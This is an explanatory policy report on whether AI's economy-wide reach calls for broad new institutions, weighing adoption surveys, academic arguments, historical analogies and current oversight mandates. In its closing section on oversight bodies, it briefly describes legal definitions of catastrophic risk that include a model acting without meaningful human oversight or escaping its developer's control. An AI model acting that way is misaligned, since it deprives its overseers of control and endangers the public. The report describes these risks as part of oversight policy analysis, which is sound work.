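# Does AI's Reach Across the Economy Call for Broad New Institutions? Technical Oversight, Redistribution, Privacy and Corporate Power

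## What is a general-purpose technology, and what is a narrow oversight body?

A general-purpose technology is one that most sectors of the economy use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in those sectors. Steam power and electricity are the usual examples. Many economists put artificial intelligence (AI) in the same class. On this basis, some policy writers argue that if AI changes work, incomes, markets and private life together, public bodies that test AI systems for a handful of dangers cannot deal with most of its effects, and societies need new democratic and economic institutions. Others reply that specialised regulators and existing law already cover most of the harms, or that sweeping new institutions would bring dangers of their own.

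### The three marks

The term "general-purpose technology" comes from the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. Their 1992 working paper, *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, which the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 1995, argued that a few key technologies drive whole eras of economic growth. Economists usually sum up their account in three features. The technology spreads to most sectors, gets better and cheaper to use over time, and helps the industries that adopt it invent products and processes of their own.

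A general-purpose technology differs from a merely popular one because many industries reorganise themselves around it. The zip fastener reached most households and became very cheap, but few industries changed how they worked because of it. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's account, improvements in the core technology make research more productive in the industries that use it, so those industries invent more. Their inventions raise demand for the core technology, which gives its makers a reason to improve it again.

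A general-purpose technology can show some of its defining traits more strongly than others. In their survey *General purpose technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) found that electricity spread faster and more evenly across American industry than information technology did, but information technology improved faster, as measured by its falling price.

Economists often shorten the term to "GPT", which invites confusion with the family of OpenAI models that bears the same three letters.

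### Wide use

Some of the most detailed evidence on AI use in the United States comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, a repeated national survey of adults aged 18 to 64. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, used it to study generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They asked each worker for their occupation, showed them its ten most important tasks according to a US government database, and asked which of those tasks they did and which of them generative AI helped with. Nearly 14,000 workers answered between August 2025 and May 2026.

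The researchers summarised the results in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's column of the same title (2026). Between August 2024 and May 2026, the share of adults who use generative AI rose from 45% to 62%, and the share of workers who use it at work rose from 33% to 45%. In more than 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five uses it. Computer and information research scientists have the highest share, at 87.3%, and animal caretakers have among the lowest, at 5.3%.

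Bick and colleagues call this pattern "widespread but shallow". Adoption rates are much lower for individual tasks, with fewer than 3% of tasks exceeding 50% and none exceeding 70%. The kind of work doesn't fully determine adoption either. Medical secretaries have a generative AI adoption rate of 16.8%, although a common measure of exposure predicts 61%. The researchers suggest that sensitive records and the consequences of mistakes are likely reasons for the gap.

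Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares three surveys from the end of 2025 whose figures differ widely, mainly because they count different things. About 18% of US firms had adopted AI, about 41% of the workforce used generative AI at work, and about 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while firms with at least 250 make up 0.9% of all firms and provide 56.2% of the jobs. Large firms adopt AI more often, so the share of firms that have adopted it is much lower than the share of people who work at those firms.

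The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI in any business function. The share that said yes grew from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% in the survey period that ended on 1 November 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied that tracks the Bureau's data. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) calculated that the average among firms with at least 250 employees was 40.7% over the six surveys to early October. Willison also noticed that in October the Bureau changed its question to ask about "Super Intelligence", in response to an executive order. The new wording seems to have made little difference, since the national figure was 24.6% just before the change and 24.2% just after it.

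AI use varies widely by sector. In spring 2026 the rate was 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The differences between countries are larger. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20% of EU enterprises used AI in 2025, with national rates from 5.2% in Romania to 42.0% in Denmark, as the Cyprus Mail reported in *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025).

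The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) gives a much higher figure, reporting that more than half of all businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) traces the September figure, 55.9%, to the customers of Ramp, a company that sells payment cards and expense software to businesses. Because Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American firms, the Census Bureau's figure is the better guide to the country as a whole.

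Firms that have adopted AI often use it lightly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 57% of AI-using firms apply it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a data series by Bick, Blandin and Deming, estimates that generative AI saved American workers about 2.2% of their total working hours in early 2026, up from 1.6% a year before.

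AI is widely used if that means it is present in most sectors and occupations, but not yet if it means that most of the work in those sectors depends on it. People arguing about institutions often infer dependence from presence, but the adoption figures support only the claim that AI is present.

### Steady improvement and further invention

AI models are clearly improving. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve research note, describes a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates them. METR records how long software tasks take human experts, then finds the length of task that a given model completes half of the time. That length has been doubling every several months. The chips that run the models have also become much cheaper per unit of computing, although memory has become a bottleneck and the note does not track what firms finally pay.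 These gains are easiest to measure in software, and AI may not improve at the same pace in other kinds of work.

Evidence on whether AI prompts new inventions is older and more scattered. *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (2026) sorts patents from 1980 to 2019 into core AI, traditional robots, and robots with AI built into them. It concludes that AI increasingly spreads by becoming part of other fields' inventions, which is what the third mark requires, but its patents predate the current generation of models. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) reviews research on individual companies and calls the evidence mixed: firms that invest in AI grow faster by bringing out new products, but the returns go mostly to larger firms that already have the resources to exploit it. It also notes a broad case for treating AI as a general method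 of invention, a tool that speeds up research itself.

*AI and the Economy* (2026) states flatly that AI satisfies all three conditions. It lists fields in which AI enables new inventions, from medicine to education, but gives no threshold for meeting the conditions. Soto and his co-authors are more guarded. They describe a usual order of events for general-purpose technologies, in which capability first becomes better and cheaper, investment and adoption follow, and measurable gains in national productivity come last, often years later. By July 2026 they saw plenty of the first two and no clear sign of the last. This is consistent with a general-purpose technology at an early stage, but also with a technology whose effects stay concentrated in a few industries, and only later data can tell the two apart. For the debate about institutions, it is reasonable to grant that AI is a general-purpose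 technology, since the harder disagreements are about what follows from that.

### Three ideas that share the word "general"

Calling AI a general-purpose technology is a claim about its role in the economy. The claim covers the whole family of AI techniques, including systems that do only one job, such as scoring loan applications. Electricity is also a general-purpose technology, although it does nothing that resembles thinking.

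The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality and is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", however its maker sells it. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such models with task-specific systems, which developers train to predict one outcome from examples with known answers. An evaluator can check a task-specific system by holding back some of those examples and counting its errors on them. A general-purpose model has no single task to check, so evaluators test broad abilities such as reasoning, and they can often learn little from the results about how the model will perform in a particular hospital or law office.

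Wang and colleagues conclude that the model itself is a poor target for regulation, and they recommend rules that address its uses and their effects instead. The same model may write children's stories, screen job applicants and draft contracts, and each use carries its own risks. These uses share mostly technical features, such as the model's size or the computing power used to build it, which are weak guides to harm. Their argument is mainly about what rules should target, but they also hold that general-purpose models call for some new regulatory tools to enforce both existing and new laws. They note that some people advocate entirely new laws and institutions, while others prefer to adapt existing laws.

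Human-level general AI, often called artificial general intelligence, means AI with the ability to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, about as well as they do it. Researchers disagree about the exact threshold. The case for new institutions need not depend on AI reaching it, because a technology well short of human ability can still unsettle wages or expose private data in every industry. Some proposals do depend on it, especially those based on the expectation that machines will replace most paid work, and readers should judge them on that stronger assumption, not on the adoption figures above.

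### The narrow oversight body

A narrow oversight body is a public body whose legal task is to test or supervise AI systems for a short list of dangers. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute nearly fits this definition, but a government decision, not an act of Parliament, set its task. Its staff test frontier models, the most capable general models of the day, for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons.

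"Narrow" here refers to the range of dangers a body oversees, not to its power or to the number of industries that use the models it tests. A body that could block a model's release, but only because of risks such as weapons and hacking, would still be narrow. A broad body might consider every effect of AI and have no power beyond publishing its opinions. Supporters of broader institutions base much of their case on the limited range of dangers a narrow body covers. A model could pass every test for dangerous abilities, without any mistake by the testers, and still allow an insurer to do without half of its clerks.

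### Three meanings of "broad institution"

People who call for broad institutions may have any of three quite different things in mind.

One is a single agency responsible for many kinds of AI harm across many industries. A jobseeker rejected by a faulty hiring system and a patient misled by a chatbot would take their complaints to the same office.

Another is the cross-sectoral rule, a law that applies in every industry, as general privacy, tax and labour laws do. Such a rule does not require an AI agency. The European Union's general data protection law, which took effect years before ChatGPT appeared, binds hospitals, shops and banks. National data protection authorities enforce it alongside the courts.

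The third meaning concerns who owns assets and who holds political power. A state might build up a sovereign wealth fund (a pool of publicly owned investments) and pay its returns to citizens, or it might limit what companies can spend on elections. Neither measure involves inspecting AI systems, and either could be worth adopting even if AI had never been invented.

An argument for one of these may not support the others, so two people who both say they favour broad institutions can disagree about every concrete proposal. Evidence that workers are losing income supports some form of tax and benefit policy, which an ordinary finance ministry can run, but it gives no reason to merge the regulators of medicine and banking. Objections also apply to some proposals more than others. A common worry about a single powerful agency is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry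 it oversees. This is a serious concern for one office that every AI company would have reason to try to influence, but much less so for a privacy statute that individuals can enforce in court.

### The dispute and the four responses

Supporters of broad institutions argue that AI's most important social effects will come from systems that work as intended, and that nobody now has the job of dealing with those effects. Critics answer that labour ministries, competition authorities, courts and data protection offices already have that job, and that they mainly lack money, technical staff or the will to act.

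This report considers four responses to AI's reach across the economy. Narrow technical oversight tests AI systems for specified dangers before or after their release. Redistribution moves income, or ownership of income-earning assets, to people who would otherwise lose out. Privacy law limits what information organisations may collect about people and what they may infer from it. Checks on corporate political power limit AI companies' influence over the governments that are supposed to regulate them. A country could adopt all four, creating a new institution or changing an existing one for each.

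## Does AI's reach across the economy show that new institutions are needed?

The case for creating new institutions, instead of improving old ones, rests on an argument that starts from AI's spread through the economy. Its supporters rarely set out every step, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. AI is entering every sector of the economy.
2. Its use will cost many people income, privacy or political equality.
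3. Existing institutions, including bodies that test AI systems for a few dangers, neither prevent these losses nor make up for them.
4. Therefore societies need broad new institutions.

The first three statements are mainly empirical. Surveys of workers and firms already support the claim that AI is present in nearly every sector. The claim about losses is largely a forecast and partly a value judgement, since people disagree about how much political inequality is too much. Researchers can check the claim about existing institutions, but the answer varies by country. For example, a clerk who loses a job to software can usually get far more generous unemployment benefits in Denmark than in Mississippi.

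The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that new institutions would do better than improved versions of the old ones. A labour ministry might fail displaced workers because it lacks the legal power to help them, in which case it needs a new law. If it has the power but too little money, it needs a larger budget, and a new agency in its place could be just as underfunded.

### Dafoe's three lenses

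Much of the theory behind the argument appears in the political scientist Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2022), the opening chapter of an Oxford handbook. He looks at AI through three "lenses": as a general-purpose technology, an information technology and an intelligence technology. He offers his claims about each as hypotheses for further study.

As a general-purpose technology, AI should raise total output, perhaps by enough to leave everyone better off if the winners compensate the losers. But it is hard to know in advance which workers, firms or regions will lose, so people cannot easily insure against losing. Dafoe also suggests that workers gained from the technologies of the past two centuries arguably because those technologies made their work more valuable, and that this may not continue.

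As an information technology, AI favours large firms because training a model costs a great deal, while serving one more customer costs very little. Incomes may become less equal as a result, even if consumption becomes more equal in some ways. A billionaire and an office worker, for example, use much the same navigation apps. Dafoe also thinks it plausible that information technology weakens people's privacy against authorities while strengthening it against their social peers.

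AI, as an intelligence technology, can make decisions that people used to make, and those nominally in charge may be unable to tell whether it is serving their interests. Dafoe compares this to the old problem of controlling armies, corporations and bureaucracies. Narrow oversight bodies mostly work on problems of this kind, such as whether a model is controllable, and deal much less with the effects on wages, market structure and privacy that Dafoe derives from the other two lenses.

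Dafoe does not go straight from these effects to a call for new institutions. He starts with externalities, the side effects of one party's actions on others, and asks whether an existing or proposed institution could manage each of them. The institution has to cover the right territory and subject and legitimately represent the people affected. It also needs technical skill, administrative competence and enough influence to change behaviour.

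Dafoe uses self-driving cars as an example. Their main externality is the danger to other road users, which traffic safety agencies already manage for human drivers, so he presumes those agencies are a good fit. The agencies would still need new ways to test driving software, and the courts would have to work out how to divide liability between manufacturers and owners. Dafoe expects more difficulty when a problem is far from the work of any competent and legitimate institution, or when it involves a deep political conflict.

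The same test gives mixed results for the losses in the argument above. A finance ministry can already tax and spend across the whole country, so it fits the problem of lost income fairly well, even if it knows little about AI. Lost political equality is harder to address, because the legislators who would have to limit companies' influence may depend on it.

Lost wages are also an awkward example of an externality. When an insurer replaces its clerks with software, the clerks lose wages because demand for their work falls, as it did for candle makers when gas lighting arrived. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, and in the simplest models it does not make the economy less efficient. The case for helping the clerks therefore rests on fairness, or on the fact that they could not have bought insurance against the change.

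### The six tasks in *A Roadmap for Governing AI*

*A Roadmap for Governing AI* (2024; journal version 2025), by the Harvard political philosopher Danielle Allen, Sarah Hubbard and colleagues, makes a fuller case for thinking broadly. It applies Allen's theory of "power-sharing liberalism", which holds that people need a real share in governing their society as well as protection from interference. On this view, AI policy should protect people's ability to take part in politics and the economy, as well as their safety and privacy.

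The paper distinguishes capability risk, which comes from what an AI system itself does, from interaction risk, which arises when the system interacts with existing social arrangements. For example, a court might use software to predict which defendants will reoffend. Software that repeats racial bias from its training data poses a capability risk. The interaction risk is that judges gradually hand their decisions over to the software and the public loses faith in the courts, which could happen even if the predictions were accurate. The paper also lists labour market dislocation and the growing power of technology executives as interaction risks.

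It then sets out six tasks for governments. The first is to block and reduce harm. Danielle Allen and colleagues think the European Union's AI Act, which places duties on high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, already does much of this for individuals. They want regulators to consider harm to whole societies as well. They also criticise the Act for overlooking harms that arise before anyone uses a system, such as poor conditions for the workers who label its training data. They believe existing laws can deal with many near-term harms if agencies hire people who understand AI.

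The paper goes further on another task, detecting new capabilities and keeping them under human control. It proposes a regulatory body that would license laboratories working on models likely to have new capabilities and set conditions for releasing those models. Government departments would run their own tests on publicly owned computers. Much of this resembles a narrow oversight body with stronger powers.

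The third task is to stop people from misusing AI for fraud, cyberattacks or fake recordings, through better security, international cooperation and tools that show where a recording came from. The fourth is to steer AI towards public goods, for instance by funding research into medical or educational uses that companies would neglect.

The fifth task, a "human capital strategy", is about staffing the government, not retraining displaced workers. The paper recommends that universities encourage technical graduates to spend part of their careers in public service, and that every public agency's AI staff include people trained in ethics. The last task is to strengthen democracy through measures including ranked-choice or approval voting, non-partisan primaries and new digital tools for public participation.

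None of these wide-ranging proposals would pay an income to people whose jobs AI has eliminated. Danielle Allen and colleagues prefer to steer the economy so that people keep a productive role in it, because they think such a role gives people power as well as money. That aim is coherent, but it leaves open what happens to workers if the steering fails.

The institutions the paper proposes are also less radical than its aims. It says countries can govern AI at home through "largely familiar vehicles", meaning existing agencies with better staff and councils to coordinate them, along with the new regulatory body. For the United States, it relied heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which gave the Commerce Department several of the relevant duties. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A president can easily undo a coordinating system that a predecessor created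 by executive order, which is a reason to put such arrangements into law, whether or not they involve a new agency.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give the best-known opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they accept that AI will have profound effects. But they deny that these effects will come suddenly or that AI calls for drastic new forms of government control.

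Their argument depends on how long a new method takes to change an economy. Researchers first develop a better model, then companies build products with it, then people learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws change around them. Different things limit the speed of each stage. Hospitals, for example, have to wait for evidence before adopting a tool, because an error can kill. One company's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. Among other flaws, it relied on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

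Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. Citing the economic historian Paul David, they note that electric generators had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little by attaching an electric motor to an old factory, and the large gains came after they redesigned buildings around production lines and changed how they trained and managed workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too, which would give institutions time to adjust.

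Narayanan and Kapoor favour what they call resilience, which means preparing society to absorb harm and recover from it, and they prefer several regulators to one in charge of everything. They also want governments to strengthen social safety nets, compensate people who lose from automation, and consider taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts. They therefore agree with much of the case for redistribution and object mainly to exceptional controls on AI development.

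In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson took up Kapoor and Narayanan's question of whether AI is normal. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that Thompson accepted their view that AI will affect work slowly but thought its dangers might justify extraordinary restrictions. They call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on predicted harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the usual democratic process. A presidential decree requiring licences for AI models could meet all three conditions, while an increase in unemployment benefits, passed by a legislature to help people already out of work, would meet none.

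Resilience requires legislators to provide money and many agencies to work together. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American federal government is bad at this, after decades in which officials have accumulated procedures and opportunities to block one another. If so, Americans may fail to adapt even if they have plenty of time.

The evidence from 2026 mostly fits Kapoor and Narayanan's account of diffusion. Many American workers now use generative AI, but it has saved them little time so far and has had no clear effect on national productivity. Their essay of that year cites Thompson's observations that unemployment was below 5% and that employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. These figures are early, though, and Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* warns that the occupations most exposed to AI also differ from others in how much employers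 over-hired for them during the pandemic and how easily people can do them remotely, which makes it hard to isolate AI's effect in either direction.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even when capabilities advance quickly, so rapid progress in the models does not refute their theory. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) distinguishes releasing a product to millions of people from changing how they work. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI becomes able to improve itself repeatedly. That possibility deserves more weight now than it did in 2025, because AI does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories.

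Critics attack the historical comparison. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but argues that this does not show that AI is like earlier technologies. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, makes a narrower point that matters more for institutions. The review argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's case against early AI safety laws does not extend to laws about present harms, including the displacement of workers.

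How much time societies have to adapt is still disputed. A Carnegie Endowment paper calls Narayanan and Kapoor "patient" because they expect AI to change work over several decades. It contrasts them with an "alarmed" group who expect AI to replace much white-collar labour within about ten years. A ten-year transition would leave very little time to design a benefit system, pass it into law and start paying people. A slower transition would allow more time, but it would help workers only if governments used that time to act.

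### From a wide problem to a single institution

Even if AI causes serious losses in every sector and current institutions fail to deal with them, it doesn't follow that one broad institution should do so. Every sector may need an institution to deal with AI's effects without all of them needing the same one, just as every patient needs a doctor but not necessarily the same doctor.

Fire is a useful comparison for AI because it can break out in any building, yet most countries have no single authority for all its effects. Building codes make fires less likely to spread, fire brigades put them out and insurers pay for the damage. These institutions share information, but a fire brigade would gain little from also providing insurance.

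An institution can also be broad in one respect and narrow in another. Unemployment insurance deals with only one kind of harm, the loss of a job, but it covers most industries and usually pays regardless of which technology was to blame. This is an advantage in the case of AI, because a firm may dismiss workers after adopting AI, losing a customer and moving an office abroad in the same year. A fund only for victims of AI would have to determine which of these caused each job loss.

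The economist Jan Tinbergen stated a more general principle in *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1952). Tinbergen's rule holds that a government with several independent targets needs at least as many independent policy instruments. A target is a result the government wants, such as a certain level of employment, and an instrument is something it controls directly, such as a tax rate.

A simple example shows why. Let S be the safety of AI systems and W the income of displaced workers, each on some suitable scale. The government controls T, the strictness of its safety tests, and B, the level of benefits. Suppose that stricter tests make systems safer and also save some jobs by delaying their release, while benefits affect only incomes:

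S = 2T

W = T + 2B

Suppose the government wants S to be 10 and W to be 15. It must set T at 5 to bring S to 10, but without benefits, W is then only 5. To raise W to 15 by testing alone, it would have to set T at 15, which would push S to 30 and hold back many systems that were already safe enough. With benefits available, it can leave T at 5, set B at 5 and reach both targets.

The instruments also have to be independent. If the government added a second safety test with the same effects as the first, S and W would still rise in the same proportion, so the government still couldn't control them separately. In general, the effects of the instruments on n targets form a system of n equations, and a government can reach any combination of targets only if it has n instruments whose effects are not combinations of one another.

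The rule counts against relying on a single safety body. Testing is a reasonable way to find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon, but a poor way to support incomes or limit political donations. A safety institute that blocked every system likely to put someone out of work would be using one instrument for two purposes, and would serve at least one of them badly.

The rule counts less directly against a single super-agency, because it concerns the number of instruments, not offices. One agency could satisfy it by controlling benefits, privacy enforcement and safety tests. But merging offices creates no new instruments, and an agency whose only real power was to license AI models would have the same problem as the safety body, with more duties. The economist Robert Mundell added in 1962 that, where separate authorities control different instruments, each should pursue the target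 on which its instrument has the greatest relative effect. That gives some support to leaving benefits with a labour ministry and model testing with a technical institute.

Tinbergen's rule is a simplification because it assumes that governments have exact targets and know how their instruments work. A country that merely wanted safety and incomes to stay above some minimum might, with luck, achieve both using one instrument. But William Brainard showed in 1967 that a government unsure of its instruments' effects should generally use several of them even for a single target. The rule also doesn't cover whether a legislature will agree to pay for the instruments, which was often the main obstacle in the past.

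### Steam power in Britain

Industrial Britain shows how separate these problems can be. Steam engines began to drive cotton mills in the 1780s, and high-pressure engines, whose boilers sometimes exploded, spread after 1800. In the 1850s, mill owners and engineers in Manchester formed an association to inspect its members' boilers, and insurance companies soon began to offer inspection along with cover. Parliament provided for official inquiries into boiler explosions in 1882, but did not require regular examination of factory boilers until 1901. These inspections addressed a capability risk of steam power and did not deal with wages.

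The Factory Acts dealt with working conditions. The act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills, limited the hours of older children and appointed four inspectors for the whole country. Later acts required guards on dangerous machinery and, in 1847, limited women and teenagers in the textile industry to ten hours a day. Parliament extended the system to many other industries in the 1860s. These laws protected people from exhaustion and injury but did not guarantee anyone an income, and limits on children's hours could reduce a poor family's earnings.

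Meanwhile, many workers gained little from industrial growth. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per British worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. He named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845. Hand-loom weavers fared much worse than average, barely surviving on collapsing wages and 18-hour days as power looms replaced hand looms, according to the International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2025). In 1835 Parliament rejected a proposal to fix minimum rates for their work.

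Wages then caught up. Robert Allen estimates that they rose by 123% between 1840 and 1900, while output per worker rose by 90%. In his account, new machines raised the demand for capital, which was scarce, so its owners took a larger share of income. They saved and invested much of it, and once enough capital had accumulated, wages grew along with productivity. New institutions play little part in this explanation. Other historians dispute the length of the pause. Gregory Clark, for example, has estimated larger wage gains in the early nineteenth century.

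If Robert Allen is right, wages began to recover long before Britain introduced old-age pensions in 1908 and national health and unemployment insurance in 1911. This is evidence that wages can recover without broad new institutions. But the recovery came too late to do much for a weaver who was 20 in 1800 and 60 in 1840. The growth in output suggests that the country could have afforded to help such people, although heavy taxes on profits might have slowed the investment that later raised wages.

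Britain already had a broad institution for supporting incomes. Under the Poor Law, which was older than the steam engine, parishes gave relief to people in need, and some topped up low wages. In 1834, in the middle of the pause, Parliament made this system harsher and tried to restrict help for able-bodied people to the workhouse. The weavers suffered partly because the government weakened an old institution when weavers most needed it. A general law against destitution did not protect them from a Parliament that wanted to spend less on the poor, and most working people had no vote.

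### Electricity in the United States

American electrification produced several institutions, each with its own purpose. Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. Faulty wiring started fires, which cost insurers money, and in 1897 insurers, engineers and others agreed on a national wiring code. Local governments later wrote it into law. The code was a narrow safety measure that worked in almost every kind of building, and it did not require a national electricity agency.

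Electricity companies also tended to become local monopolies. In 1907, Wisconsin and New York set up commissions to regulate the companies' prices and service, and most other states did something similar over the next two decades. Some companies welcomed regulation. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electricity company, had been calling for state regulation since 1898, partly because he preferred it to competition or city ownership.

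The commissions did not bring electricity to most farms, because private companies saw little profit in building long lines to a few customers. In the mid-1930s only about one American farm in ten had electricity. The federal government created the Rural Electrification Administration in 1935 to lend money for rural lines, mostly to farmer-owned cooperatives, and by the early 1950s about nine farms in ten had electricity. This new public institution succeeded where the market and existing regulators had failed, though its task was to spread the technology, not to compensate people who lost from it.

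Income protection came from other laws. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gave most private-sector workers an enforceable right to organise and bargain collectively. The Social Security Act of the same year created old-age insurance and led every state to set up unemployment insurance. Both acts left out farm and domestic workers. The government did not pay the first regular monthly pensions until 1940, 58 years after Edison's power station opened.

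The spread of electricity explains little about when countries adopted national social insurance. American factories electrified rapidly in the 1920s, yet Congress passed no general social insurance law in that decade. About a quarter of the workforce was unemployed in 1933, and economists usually blame the Depression mainly on a collapse in banking, money and spending. Germany introduced sickness insurance in 1883 and old-age insurance in 1889, when very few of its factories used electric power. Otto von Bismarck's government hoped these programs would draw workers away from socialism. Industrial work had made millions of families in both countries dependent on a wage, but it took a political threat in Germany and an economic disaster in the United States to bring about national insurance.

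New institutions have not always required a crisis. Between 1911 and 1920, more than forty American states adopted workers' compensation, which paid people injured at work without requiring them to prove that their employer was at fault. Employers had reason to accept it because it protected them from unpredictable lawsuits. Displaced workers generally have no right to sue a firm for replacing them with a machine, so employers have less to gain from a settlement.

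People who lose their jobs to AI will at least have more protection than the weavers did. Almost every rich country now has public pensions and some form of unemployment insurance, so legislators who want to protect incomes can start by changing who qualifies, how much they receive and for how long.

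## What do AI oversight bodies check, and what do they leave out?

The public bodies that oversee advanced AI look for similar dangers but have different powers. The European Commission can order a model off the market, while the British and American institutes can test only what developers agree to show them.

### The mandates in late 2026

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers told it to concentrate on security risks, including weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, rather than on bias or freedom of speech. It also studies how people might lose control of AI systems, and some social effects, such as how well chatbots persuade people. It depends on voluntary agreements with developers for access to their models, and it can warn ministers about a model but cannot stop its release.

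The American centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also began as an AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It took its present name, CAISSI, after an executive order of September 2026 made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests their models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also checks foreign models for hidden weaknesses. Besides testing American companies' products, it represents American interests against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome.

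Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have testing agreements with the centre. But no act of Congress establishes it, so a future administration could easily close it, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. It is also small. When a software trade association endorsed Senator Todd Young's bill to strengthen the centre, it said the British institute had ten times the staff and funding.

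The European Union has gone further. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models. Developers of these models must write technical documentation and adopt a copyright policy. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. These extra duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the AI Office can add smaller ones, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

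A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. It covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It also covers large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights, which the American state laws do not. Privacy is a fundamental right in EU law, so the AI Office's task might include a model that exposed personal data on a huge scale. Job losses and market power fit less clearly within that task.

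The model duties took effect in August 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them by fining developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover and ordering them to restrict or withdraw a model. The duty to report serious incidents is still hard to apply. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the Act defines a "serious incident" for finished AI systems but not for the models inside them, so a model's developer may not know what it has to report.

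The AI Act also regulates particular uses of AI, whichever model is involved. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and emotion recognition. Firms that build or use such systems will have duties such as keeping records and providing human oversight. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027, and the duties for AI built into products such as machinery to August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

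California, New York and Illinois have passed closely related laws on frontier models. All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and they put heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments and tell the state about serious incidents. Illinois also requires an annual audit by an independent third party, which no other American law does, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). When the Illinois governor signed the bill in July, Dougherty (2026) reported that lawmakers estimate the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market.

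The three states define "catastrophic risk" in nearly the same words. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, it means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
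- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The table compares the six mandates. Its US and EU entries are based mainly on accounts by NIST, CSIS and Latham & Watkins.

| Body or law | Harms covered | What triggers review | Powers | Jobs, privacy or market power? |
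|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, serious crime, loss of control | A developer's voluntary agreement | Tests models, publishes research, advises ministers | No, apart from some research on social effects |
| US CAISSI | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, weaknesses in foreign models | A developer's voluntary agreement | Tests models, drafts voluntary standards | No; it studies competition between countries, not companies' market power |
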